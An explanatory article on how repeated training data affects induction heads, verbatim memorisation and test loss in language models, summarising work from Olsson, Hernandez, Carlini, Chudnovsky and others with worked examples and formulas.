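# How repeated training data shapes memorisation and induction heads in language models

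## Two kinds of repetition, and how induction heads and memorisation are measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its training data runs to billions of words, and much of that text repeats. Some text repeats within a single document. The surname Dursley recurs in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, and after one or two occurrences a model can complete the name by copying it from a few lines earlier. Other text repeats across the training set. One common software licence begins "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge", and those words appear at the top of thousands of code files. The model therefore trains on them thousands of times, usually with nothing earlier in the file to copy from.

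Repetition within a context, as with Dursley, means that a token, word pair or passage occurs more than once in the text the model processes at once. Repetition across training, as with the licence, means that the same passage appears in many separate training steps. The passage's repeat count is the number of times it appears over the whole run.

The two kinds of repetition can teach a model different things. For the surname, it is useful to learn a procedure, which is to find the last place where the current word occurred and predict whatever came after it. This works equally well for a variable name in a program or a string of gibberish, and it requires no stored knowledge of either. It is a simple case of in-context learning, which is using information in the prompt to predict better without changing the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). For the licence, a model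 can do well by storing the wording in its weights, and predicting from such stored associations is called in-weights learning. Once the weights predict the licence, copying from the prompt improves those predictions very little. A surname from one story, however, may never appear again, so storing it helps with almost nothing else.

Experimental evidence supports this opposition, though it is not absolute. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) summarises an image-labelling experiment by Chan and colleagues (2022) in which clusters of similar items favoured in-context learning and hindered in-weights learning. A label distribution with a few very common labels and a long tail of rare ones produced plenty of both kinds of learning.

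### Tokens, loss and the parts of a transformer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The next-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9.

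Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design as a running vector at each position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$ a head forms a query vector $q_i$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The comparisons become weights that sum to one,

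$$\alpha(i,j) = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j),$$

and the head brings over information from those positions in proportion to the weights. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding them. The account of copying that follows is therefore an account of attention.

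To study how this develops, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. If the checkpoints are too far apart, they can miss the change being studied. Aoyama and colleagues could not use OLMo, an openly released family of models, to study how copying begins because the earliest OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, by which time the change is probably over.

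### The induction circuit

A transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs can use its context only crudely. Elhage and colleagues analyse such a model as a table of bigrams ("Barack" makes "Obama" more likely) plus a set of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram has the form A … B C, where an earlier token A and the current token B together make C more likely to come next. For example, "keep … in" makes "mind" more likely. This description simplifies a little, because attention weights must sum to one, so every other token in the context affects how much A counts.

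These tables allow some copying. By one summary statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied, meaning they made an earlier token more likely to be predicted again wherever ordinary word statistics made it plausible. The tables also produce odd errors. A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it computes where to attend separately from what to predict.

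What a one-layer model of this kind cannot use is the token that followed the current one last time. Its attention score for a pair of positions depends on the tokens at those two positions, and B looks the same to it whether A or something else came before. A second layer removes the obstacle. Take the sequence A B … A, where A is "urs" and B is "leys", the last two pieces of "Dursleys":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "leys" attends one place back. It adds to the residual stream at "leys" a mark that amounts to "preceded by urs".
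2. Further on, the text reaches "urs" again. A head in the second layer forms its query from this current token and compares it with keys that carry the earlier marks. The key at the old "leys" matches.
3. The second-layer head therefore attends to the old "leys" and raises that token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

The second-layer head is the induction head. The procedure is the same whatever A and B are, unlike a skip-trigram, where training has to store each combination. Some models achieve the same behaviour in another way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found signs of heads in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, that locate the earlier A by its position and then shift that position forward by one.

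Two experiments strongly support the two-step account for small models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported a replication in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' article. In two-layer models, his group replaced the previous-token head's attention with a perfect "one place back" pattern, which recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. Replacing the induction head's attention with a simple rule recovered about 65%, and having the rule also match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, so real induction heads do somewhat more than the simple rule describes. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could blend in the key from one position earlier, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with this change developed the large gain in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models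 never showed.

### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers feed it nonsense. They draw a sequence of $n$ random tokens, repeat it once, and measure where each head attends during the second copy. Random tokens matter because no knowledge of ordinary language helps to predict them. The prefix-matching score is the average attention a head pays to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. In the form that Aoyama and colleagues use, with the indices simplified,

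$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(i,\; i-n+1).$$

The previous copy of the current token is at position $i-n$, so the token after it is at $i-n+1$. Suppose $n = 4$ and the sequence is "moss seven kite drum moss seven kite drum", with one token per word. The attention values below are invented for illustration.

| Position | Current token | Position that counts | Token there | Attention to it |
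|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | moss | 2 | seven | 0.9 |
| 6 | seven | 3 | kite | 0.8 |
| 7 | kite | 4 | drum | 0.7 |
| 8 | drum | 5 | moss | 0.6 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.75. A pure previous-token head would score zero on the same sequence, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.16. With the usual length of 50 tokens, the evenly spread head would score only about 0.014, so a real induction head stands out.

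The prefix-matching score measures only attention, but Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by both prefix matching and copying. In their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching and negatively on copying, so a high prefix-matching score is not enough to identify an induction head. Aoyama and colleagues report mainly the prefix-matching score because, in their models, it correlated strongly with a measure of each head's effect on the logits.

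### The abrupt rise of 2022

Olsson and colleagues applied the score to checkpoints from 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In ordinary models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly and early, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training (1 to 3 billion in the small models). In-context learning, measured as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a context, improved in the same window from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. It then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, at every model size. A drop of 0.4 nats means the probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high, on a geometric average.

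In the Harry Potter paragraph, the loss on "leys" in "The Dursleys" fell sharply over that window. The loss on the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley" and the model now predicted "Dursley" again. Induction heads would produce both effects. None of these models went through its training data twice, so deliberate repetition across training played no part in these changes.

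The timing alone does not establish that induction heads cause the gain. Each model was trained only once, and the larger ones had only 14 or 15 checkpoints. Models might also begin to combine their layers in general during this window, with induction heads as one of several results. Ablation, or disabling a component to see which behaviour is lost, gives stronger evidence. In small attention-only models, ablations suggested that induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and called the evidence there correlational. The wider claim that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models is now disputed. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute the learning of tasks from a few examples to a different set of heads.

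### Testing for memorised passages

Memorisation needs a different kind of test because researchers can't read a passage off the weights. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out that defining memorisation as "anything the weights store" would require researchers to work out everything the model had learned. Researchers instead test what they can get the model to output. Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word when given its opening.

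The usual criterion goes back to Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors. A passage from the training data is k-extractable if the model, given its first k tokens, generates the next k tokens exactly. The model generates by greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, set k to 32. They also compute a memorisation score, the share of continuation tokens that match position by position:

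$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{matching tokens}}{\text{tokens in the continuation}}.$$

A passage counts as extractable only if it scores 1. For example, if each word of the licence is a token, punctuation is ignored and k is 4, the prompt is "Permission is hereby granted" and the true continuation is "free of charge to". If a model generates "free of cost to", three of the four tokens match, so the passage scores 0.75 and fails, although a reader would say the model has memorised the licence. At k = 32, a passage with a single wrong token scores 31/32, or about 0.97, and also fails.

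A small error can also lower the score by much more than one token's worth. In an invented example from Biderman and colleagues, the true text says that a defendant named Billy Bob is on trial for tax fraud, and the model turns the statement into a question. The words "on trial for tax" all appear, but one place late, so they don't count as matches and the score is 0.3.

The test can also err in the other direction, by counting text as memorised when the model never stored it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, note that a model can complete "Go Go Go …" or a run of ascending numbers from the pattern alone. An induction head could complete the first of these, so repetition within a context can be mistaken for memorisation. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, estimated the size of the problem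 with a control. They took passages from the Pile, a public text collection used to train GPT-Neo, and gave the same prompts to GPT-Neo and to GPT-2, which had different training data. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages exactly. GPT-2 at a similar size completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. The sample deliberately over-represented passages with many duplicates, so the 40% does not estimate the rate for the Pile as a whole, but the gap between the models is much too large for easy text to explain.

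Carlini and colleagues used the same sample to relate extraction to repeat count. They grouped passages by how often they occurred, from 2 to 900 times, with 1,000 passages in each group. The extractable share rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count, though passages with only a few duplicates could sometimes be extracted. Measured memorisation also depended on prompt length. They extracted 33% of the passages from the 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of prompt and 65% with 450, asking for the next 50 tokens each time.

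A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised a passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that a model does not memorise everything in its training data, and that a given procedure does not extract everything the model has memorised. Greedy decoding can also miss text that sampling would often produce. Suppose a model is almost certain of 31 tokens in a continuation, but at the remaining position gives the right token a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.45. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token every time, so the extraction fails, but sampling would produce the full text in about two attempts out of five. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a measure that catches such cases by computing the probability of the whole continuation. Earlier work used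 a cut-off as low as 0.001. Exact match under greedy decoding remains the most common test, both in research and in developers' reports on new models.

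## Why a middling number of repeats raises test loss most

A model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears more often in its training data. Repetition also harms the model's predictions on other text, which researchers measure with test loss, the average next-token loss on text that the model never trained on. When a fixed share of training goes to repeated text, a few repeats raise test loss only a little, and many thousands usually raise it less than an intermediate number, often around a hundred.

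### A small pool, repeated many times

In the main early experiment, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In a typical run, the model saw 90% of those tokens only once. The other 10% came from repeating a small pool of text drawn at random from the same data. The repeated tokens in these runs added up to 10 billion, so a smaller pool meant more repeats. A pool of 1 billion tokens appeared 10 times, and a pool of 10 million appeared 1,000 times. In other runs the repeated share ranged from 1% to 90%, and model size varied about a thousandfold.

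"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" expresses the damage as effective model size, the size of a normally trained model that performs equally well. In its main example, an 800-million-parameter model saw 0.1% of its data about 100 times, so the repeats made up a tenth of its training tokens. Its test loss rose nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model, according to the results section (the abstract says 400 million), which means its effective size fell by at least half.

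Larger models were damaged most at lower repeat counts. At 1,220 repeats, models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models about 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. At 122 repeats, models with around a billion parameters were damaged most. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the two edges of the damaged region, where the harm is half its maximum, and found that both fall roughly with the square root of the parameter count.

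If that trend continued to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, showing them the same text just twice would do considerable damage. Hernandez and colleagues added that this holds only for a budget of 100 billion tokens, much less than such models usually get, and that longer training would probably reduce the harm. The fits were also noisy, and a clean trend appeared only after they averaged the results over several fractions of repeated data.

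### Loss that falls, rises and falls again

With 90% repeated data and between 100 and 10,000 repeats, test loss fell at first, rose in the middle of training and then fell again. Other researchers had already found this pattern, called double descent, in many kinds of model as either model size or training time increased. With 50% repeated data, test loss stayed on a long plateau instead of rising.

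The bumps and plateaus came when the training loss on the repeated pool approached zero, as the model nearly finished memorising it. Developers can track this loss during training as a warning sign. A smaller set of runs on Python code showed the same general pattern with more noise. In the main runs, copying from the context worsened much more than overall test loss.

Some of the harm remained after the models forgot the memorised text. Hernandez and colleagues took models from the worst point of the curve and trained them further on Python (fine-tuning). The fine-tuned models did worse than models trained on Python from scratch, by the equivalent of a 1.6-fold cut in size. They also took several billion tokens to catch up with models pre-trained on unique text, although they forgot the repeated pool fairly quickly. This lasting harm required extreme repetition. The paper's discussion section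 gives the repeated share as 90% and the damage before fine-tuning as a 73-fold cut in effective size, but another passage describes the same comparison with a 50% share.

### When memorising lowers the average loss

Why would a tenth of the data do so much damage? Hernandez and colleagues offer an informal argument about what training rewards. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of roughly 2.0 nats per token, a 400-million-parameter model has about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of zero. Suppose the larger model could memorise the repeated 10% at the price of predicting everything else as badly as the smaller one. Its average training loss would be

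$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98,$$

which is slightly below 2.0. Training lowers the average loss, so it would favour the trade even though the model gets worse on all new text.

The margin is thin, and the same numbers give a break-even point, which Hernandez and colleagues do not work out. If $f$ is the repeated share, the trade pays when $2.2(1-f) < 2.0$, so

$$f > 1 - \frac{2.0}{2.2} \approx 0.09.$$

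Giving up half of the model's effective size is therefore worthwhile only if repeats make up more than about 9% of training. A smaller share can still justify a smaller reduction. At 3%, the trade is worthwhile until the loss on unique text rises from 2.0 to 2.0/0.97, or about 2.06. If halving a model's size raises its loss by 0.2 nats, a rise of 0.06 corresponds to a roughly 1.2-fold cut in size. The largest cut that Hernandez and colleagues measured at 3% was 1.15-fold, so the argument gives about the right scale there. At 50%, it would allow the loss to double, far more than the damage they saw, so it gives only an upper limit on the damage.

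The argument also leaves out the repeat count, so the sum is 1.98 whether 10% of training is ten repeats of a large pool or 10,000 repeats of a tiny one. Hernandez and colleagues guess that the peak comes from limits on the model's capacity. A large pool repeated a few times is too big to memorise, and each passage appears too rarely. A tiny pool is easy to memorise and takes up little capacity. Somewhere between the two, the model can memorise the pool but has to use much of its capacity to do so.

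A rough calculation shows how quickly the storage burden changes. A loss of 2.0 nats is about 2.9 bits, so memorising a token means storing about 2.9 bits that the model could not otherwise predict. For the 800-million-parameter model with a 10% repeated share, that gives:

| Repeats | Tokens in the pool | Bits to store per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 billion | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 million | 0.36 |
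| 1,000 | 10 million | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 0.0036 |

The amount of repeated text to memorise is trivial at 10,000 repeats. Where test loss peaks, it is about a third of a bit per parameter, and it isn't obvious why memorising this much should take up half of a model's capacity. Hernandez and colleagues only suspect that capacity is the explanation, and they did not measure how many parameters the memorised text used. In their arithmetic, they assume how much capacity memorising takes. They also compare two finished models without showing that training gets from one to the other.

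### The same peak with budgets that fit the model

Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, which makes the runs hard to compare with later practice. Since 2022, a common reference point has been about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the "Chinchilla" rule after a DeepMind model. The 800-million-parameter model had 125 tokens per parameter, and the smallest models had tens of thousands.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reran the experiment with token budgets tied to model size. They trained six models with 34 to 344 million parameters on deduplicated educational web pages, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. Budgets ranged from a quarter of the 20-token rule to four times the rule, except that the largest model had only the standard budget. Repeated documents always made up 10% of the training data.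 They were copied whole, word for word, and shuffled in among the rest.

In every combination of model and budget, test loss was highest at an intermediate repeat count. This peak was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss of a matching run without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. The peaks were broad, and in some sweeps the loss only partly recovered at very high repeat counts.

A 3% rise in loss may sound harmless, but loss falls so slowly with extra computing that even a small rise wastes a lot of it. To put a number on this, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the six runs without repeats at the standard budget:

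$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 \times 10^5 \, C^{-0.317},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and 2.365 is the estimated floor that no amount of training would get below. For any run with repeats, they read off the amount of computing $C^*$ at which the curve reaches the same loss. The compute-equivalent loss is the wasted share, $1 - C^*/C$.

Their largest model makes a good worked example:

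1. At 20 tokens per parameter, 344 million parameters call for 6.88 billion tokens.
2. A tenth of these, 688 million tokens, go to repeated documents.
3. The loss is worst at about 155 repeats, so the pool holds 688 million / 155, or about 4.4 million tokens.
4. Training takes about $1.42 \times 10^{19}$ operations. For that much computing the curve gives a loss of about 2.93, and the run with repeats ends roughly 0.08 nats higher.
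5. A run without repeats would reach the same loss with about 67% of the computing, so the compute-equivalent loss is 0.33.

Leaving out the repeated documents and stopping early would have reduced training compute by only about a tenth, so the 4.4 million tokens did much more harm than their share of the compute suggests. The compute-equivalent loss at the worst repeat count was 0.19 for the two smallest models, 0.21 for the next two, 0.26 at 153 million parameters and 0.33 at 344 million.

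The worst repeat count fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to 155 for the largest. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted it as

$$R^{\text{peak}} = 2.31 \times 10^{10} \, N^{-0.96},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a model twice as large has its peak at about half as many repeats. This is steeper than the square-root trend of 2022, but the exponent depends on what counts as a parameter. These models have a vocabulary of over 150,000 tokens, and in the smallest one the vocabulary tables take up 29 of the 34 million parameters. Without those tables the largest model is 34 times the size of the smallest, not ten times, and the exponent implied by the two end points drops to about 0.6, which is close to the 2022 result.

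The most damaging pool grew from about 50,000 tokens to 4.4 million over the same range. Chudnovsky and colleagues conclude that the capacity to memorise grows faster than compute, but in their fit the pool grows as $C^{0.93}$, which is slightly slower than compute, though much faster than the token budget.

Another result from Chudnovsky and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the capacity explanation. If a model of a given size could hold a fixed amount of text, the most damaging pool should stay the same size when training lasts longer. With a fixed repeated share, the worst repeat count would then rise in proportion to the token budget. They varied the budget 16-fold for their four smallest models and found no strong effect on the worst repeat count. The most damaging pool must therefore have grown roughly in proportion to the budget, even though the models stayed the same size.

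The paper treats the existence of the peak as the robust finding and the exact losses as point estimates, because the curve behind the compute-equivalent losses has three adjustable constants and only six data points. Each setting was run once, and all the runs used one data set. The formula for the worst repeat count also breaks down outside the tested range. At about 62 billion parameters it gives a count of one, which means the data is seen only once and nothing repeats, so the formula can't be used to predict what happens in the largest current models.

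### A linear regression with the same peak

The peak could come from something specific to transformers, such as attention or the way they train. To test this, Chudnovsky and colleagues looked for the same peak in ordinary linear regression, which has neither attention nor layers. Each example has many random features, and the outcome depends on all of them, but the regression uses only the first $m$, so the rest act as noise. The data contain $n$ examples that appear once and $d$ examples that appear $r$ times each.

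Repeating an example differs from adding new ones because of this noise. Ten new examples have ten different hidden parts, which partly cancel, and their sum has ten times the variance of one. Ten copies of one example share the same hidden part, so the noise adds up in full and its variance is a hundred times as large. The signal from the repeated examples therefore grows with $r$ while the variance of their noise grows with $r^2$. Let $C_u$ and $C_d$ be the matrices of summed products of the visible features, for the unique and repeated examples respectively. The signal enters through $S = C_u + rC_d$ and the noise through $V = C_u + r^2C_d$, and the expected test error is

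$$\lVert\beta_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 \left[ 1 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left( S^{-1} V S^{-1} \right)\right].$$

The factor in front is the strength of the hidden features. The 1 in the brackets is error that no regression on the visible features could avoid, and the trace is the extra error from fitting noise.

Invented numbers make the peak visible. Take 100 visible features, 9,000 unique examples and 1,000 further rows for repeats, so that repeats fill 10% of the data. Replacing the matrices with their approximate averages gives:

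| Repeats | Distinct repeated examples | Extra error (the trace) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.019 |

With one repeat, the extra rows are just more data. With 1,000 repeats, the regression fits the noise in a single example almost perfectly, but this distorts only one of the 100 directions in which its coefficients can vary. With 100 repeats, the noise of ten examples distorts ten directions, and each example still carries enough weight to raise test loss substantially. Simulations by Chudnovsky and colleagues matched their formula and showed the same kind of peak.

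So a peak is not unique to transformers, and explaining one doesn't require attention, depth or a particular training method. But the regression, which Chudnovsky and colleagues themselves call a toy model, doesn't explain where the peak falls in language models. They point out that larger regressions peak at larger pools, as language models do. For a fixed 10% share, however, the approximation used in the table puts the worst repeat count at about $n/m$, the number of unique examples per coefficient. The worst count should then double when the data double, and stay the same when model and data grow together. The language models did the opposite in both cases.

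### Repeating the whole corpus

Developers who run short of text often repeat all of it for several epochs, or full passes through the data. At first, this does much less harm than the repetition in the subset experiments. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. Each passage appeared four times in that run, far fewer than the hundred or so repeats that did the most damage in the subset experiments.

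The most detailed measurements so far come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, who trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. They compared each run with runs on fresh text to find how much fresh data the repeats replaced. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs for budgets up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The extra loss, compared with fresh text and equal computing, followed

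$$\Delta L = 0.0203 \, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = (R-1)\frac{N}{U},$$

in bits per byte of text, where $R$ is the number of epochs, $N$ the parameter count and $U$ the number of unique tokens. Four epochs at a total of 20 tokens per parameter leave five unique tokens per parameter, so $z = 3/5$ and the extra loss is about 0.012 bits per byte, roughly 1% of the loss of their small models.

With many epochs the comparison reverses. In one set of runs, Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion tokens in total, repeating smaller amounts of text for more epochs. Its loss was 1.113 bits per byte with one epoch, 1.124 with four, 1.280 with 16 and 1.868 with 32. Loss rose 68% between one epoch and 32, with no sign of recovery, whereas the largest increase in the 2026 subset runs was 4.2%. In the subset experiments, 90% of the text is fresh however small the repeated pool becomes.

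Older formulas missed this rise. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues gives repeated tokens less and less value, so its predicted loss levels off, and they noted that it badly underestimated the loss of runs with 44 epochs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports loss that goes up when a model sees the same text too often. To account for the rise, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a separate penalty that grows with the number of extra epochs and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. Their formula fitted their own runs and those of Muennighoff and colleagues better than the older one did. Because the penalty only grows, it can't describe double descent or the recovery at very high repeat counts.

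Whether larger models tolerate less repetition depends on whether the amount of unique text grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the unique text grew with the model, the best number stayed near 4 on web text.

They also ran a version of the subset experiment at 20 tokens per parameter, with half of the budget going to a subset repeated eight times. On web text, the extra loss fell from 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion, whereas the compute-equivalent losses of Chudnovsky and colleagues rose with model size. This apparent conflict may arise because eight repeats is far below the worst count for models of this size. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, because larger models need more extra compute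 to close the same gap in loss.

Developers sometimes repeat a small, high-quality collection to lower the model's loss on new text from the same domain, and some repetition helps. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 520 million parameters did better with 8 repeats of its target text than with 4 or 16. Its loss was about 0.52 nats lower with 8 repeats than with 16. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), the best repeat count rose slightly with model size when tokens per parameter stayed fixed. Under the same condition, the repeat count that most raises loss on general text fell with model size, so one count can't be used to predict the other.

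The arrangement of the repeats also affects loss. Chai and Xiong compared two runs with the same amount of unique text and the same number of extra exposures. Showing a smaller subset four times gave a slightly higher loss than showing a larger one twice, by 0.004 bits per byte, which fits the rising side of the peak. Showing each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

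Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, makes repetition less harmful. Lovelace and colleagues raised it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 and cut their repetition penalty by about 70%, though models that saw their data only once did slightly worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that larger models need stronger weight decay, and that without tuning they can wrongly look worse than small ones when data are scarce. Chudnovsky and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.01, and Hernandez and colleagues did not vary it, so it is unknown how much of the peak would remain under strong weight decay.

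## What repeated training data did to copying and induction heads

Test loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can rise only slightly even when one ability is badly damaged. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying separately and found that, with 3% repeated data at the worst repeat count, effective model size fell by at most 1.15-fold measured by test loss but by up to threefold measured by copying. They also found weaker induction heads, and proposed that memorising the repeated text pushes out the parts of the model that generalise.

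Good evidence shows that repeated training data damages copying. The fall in induction heads is smaller and harder to interpret, and nobody has shown directly in a language model that memorised text displaces them.

### One paragraph, eleven times

For the copying test, Hernandez and colleagues pasted the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row and measured the loss on the result. The first copy has nothing to copy from, but the other ten do, so a model that copies well can predict about 91% of the tokens from the context. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats on the first copy. If it then copies almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.1 on the rest, its average is about 0.36. If the earlier copies are no use to it, the average stays at 3. (These numbers are invented.)

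The score therefore depends mostly on copying. But the novel is famous, and a model that had memorised its opening would score well without copying, so the improvement from one copy to the next is better evidence of copying than the average score.

A threefold cut means that a model with 300 million parameters copies no better than a normal one with 100 million. Its test loss would still match that of a normal model with about 260 million parameters, which would copy far better. Repetition therefore damages copying more than an overall decline in the model can explain.

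Too little training on text where copying helps is also an unlikely explanation. When 3% of the training tokens were repeated data, 97 billion of the 100 billion tokens were still unique text, where copying was just as useful as before. Olsson and colleagues had seen induction heads form within about 5 billion tokens.

The failure was clearest in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, the smallest design that can form the standard induction circuit. When repeated data did the most damage, further copies of the paragraph did not help this model at all.

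### "Potters" and "unDursleyish"

Hernandez and colleagues also compared small attention-only models trained with and without repeated data, token by token, on the Harry Potter paragraph. The largest gap was on the name "Potters", which the tokeniser splits into "Pot" and "ters". On later occurrences, the one-layer model trained without repeats gave "ters" a probability of over 97% (a loss of about 0.03 nats), while the one trained with repeats gave it under 4% (at least 3.2 nats).

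This result isn't evidence about induction heads, because an ordinary one-layer model can't form them. It can still complete "Potters" through a cruder kind of copying, in which an earlier "ters" and the current "Pot" together make another "ters" more likely. This pattern is one of the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues described. Repeated data damaged this copying too, so the harm extends beyond induction heads.

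The two-layer models give the more relevant example. The novel describes Mrs Dursley's sister as "unDursleyish", a word that is unlikely to appear often enough in training data for a model to learn it. To predict "ley" after "urs", the model has to copy the ending from the recent appearance of the name Dursley. The model trained without repeated data did this much better than the model trained with it.

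In the two-layer comparison, however, the model trained on repeated data sometimes did better on a name that had already appeared. A few tokens from one paragraph can illustrate failures but can't establish how common they are.

### Three figures for the fall in prefix matching

Hernandez and colleagues measured prefix-matching scores to find out whether induction heads themselves had weakened. They converted the scores to effective model size, as they had for test loss and copying. They report the size of the fall as 32%, 1.47-fold and twofold, which look like three different results.

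The first two figures are the same average, since a 1.47-fold cut leaves $1/1.47 \approx 0.68$ of the effective size, a 32% reduction. The paper doesn't explain how it got the twofold figure, so 1.47 is the safer number to use. But that average is not directly comparable with the threefold fall in copying, which is a maximum.

| Stated fall in effective model size | What it measures | Kind of figure |
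|---|---|---|
| 1.15-fold | Test loss, 3% repeated data | Maximum |
| 3-fold | Loss on the 11 copies, 3% repeated data | Maximum |
| 1.47-fold, or 32% | Prefix-matching score | Average |
| 2-fold | Prefix-matching score | No stated derivation |

Another limit of the result is that prefix matching suffered more than test loss only when the share of repeated data was low, except in a model with 1.5 million parameters and 50% repeated data. If memorisation specifically damages induction heads, one might expect the extra damage to prefix matching to grow as the model has more to memorise.

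This doesn't refute the idea, because the "extra" harm is relative to test loss. When the repeated share is high, test loss also gets much worse, so induction heads could keep weakening without showing extra harm. The pattern does narrow the claim, since repetition harmed prefix matching disproportionately in mild cases but mostly harmed performance overall in severe ones.

Comparing models at the worst repeat count also exaggerates the damage, because it selects the worst of several noisy results. If repetition had no effect but each measurement of effective size varied by about 10% from run to run, the worst of eight repeat counts would still show an average fall of about 14%, or 1.16-fold. Noise of that size can't produce a threefold fall in copying, but it matters more for modest effects, such as the fall in prefix matching.

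The threefold figure is at the upper end for 3% repetition because it comes from a repeat count chosen to do the most harm. Duplicated passages in a real corpus occur anywhere from twice to thousands of times, and at the same 3% share they would probably do less harm.

### Does memorisation push induction heads out?

If the capacity explanation of the loss peak is right, memorised text takes up the most capacity at the worst repeat counts. Copying and prefix matching also suffer at those counts, so, on the displacement argument, memorised text must be taking up capacity that induction heads would have used.

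Hernandez and colleagues offered this only as a possible mechanism. Others have used similar ideas to explain double descent. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats double descent as competition between memorising and generalising circuits. It extends an account first developed for grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule.

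Copying and induction heads both declined, but this does not show that memorisation displaced the induction heads. Hernandez and colleagues did not check whether the memorised text took over capacity that those heads had used before.

Alternatively, the induction head might still work, but associations from memorised text might interfere by raising the score of a wrong token. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and the right one leads by 3.5 logits, it has a probability of 97%. If a memorised association then raises the wrong token's score by 6.7 logits, the right token's probability falls to 4%, although the induction head contributes exactly as much as before. Interference could explain poor copying but not the fall in prefix matching. The prefix-matching score depends only on where heads attend, so attention must also have changed.

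In attention-only models, researchers can separate these possibilities with logit attribution, which measures how much each head raised or lowered each token's logit. This works because every head adds its output to the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the total. If repeated data weakened the induction heads, they should contribute less to the correct token's logit, whereas if interference was the problem, other contributions should lower that logit.

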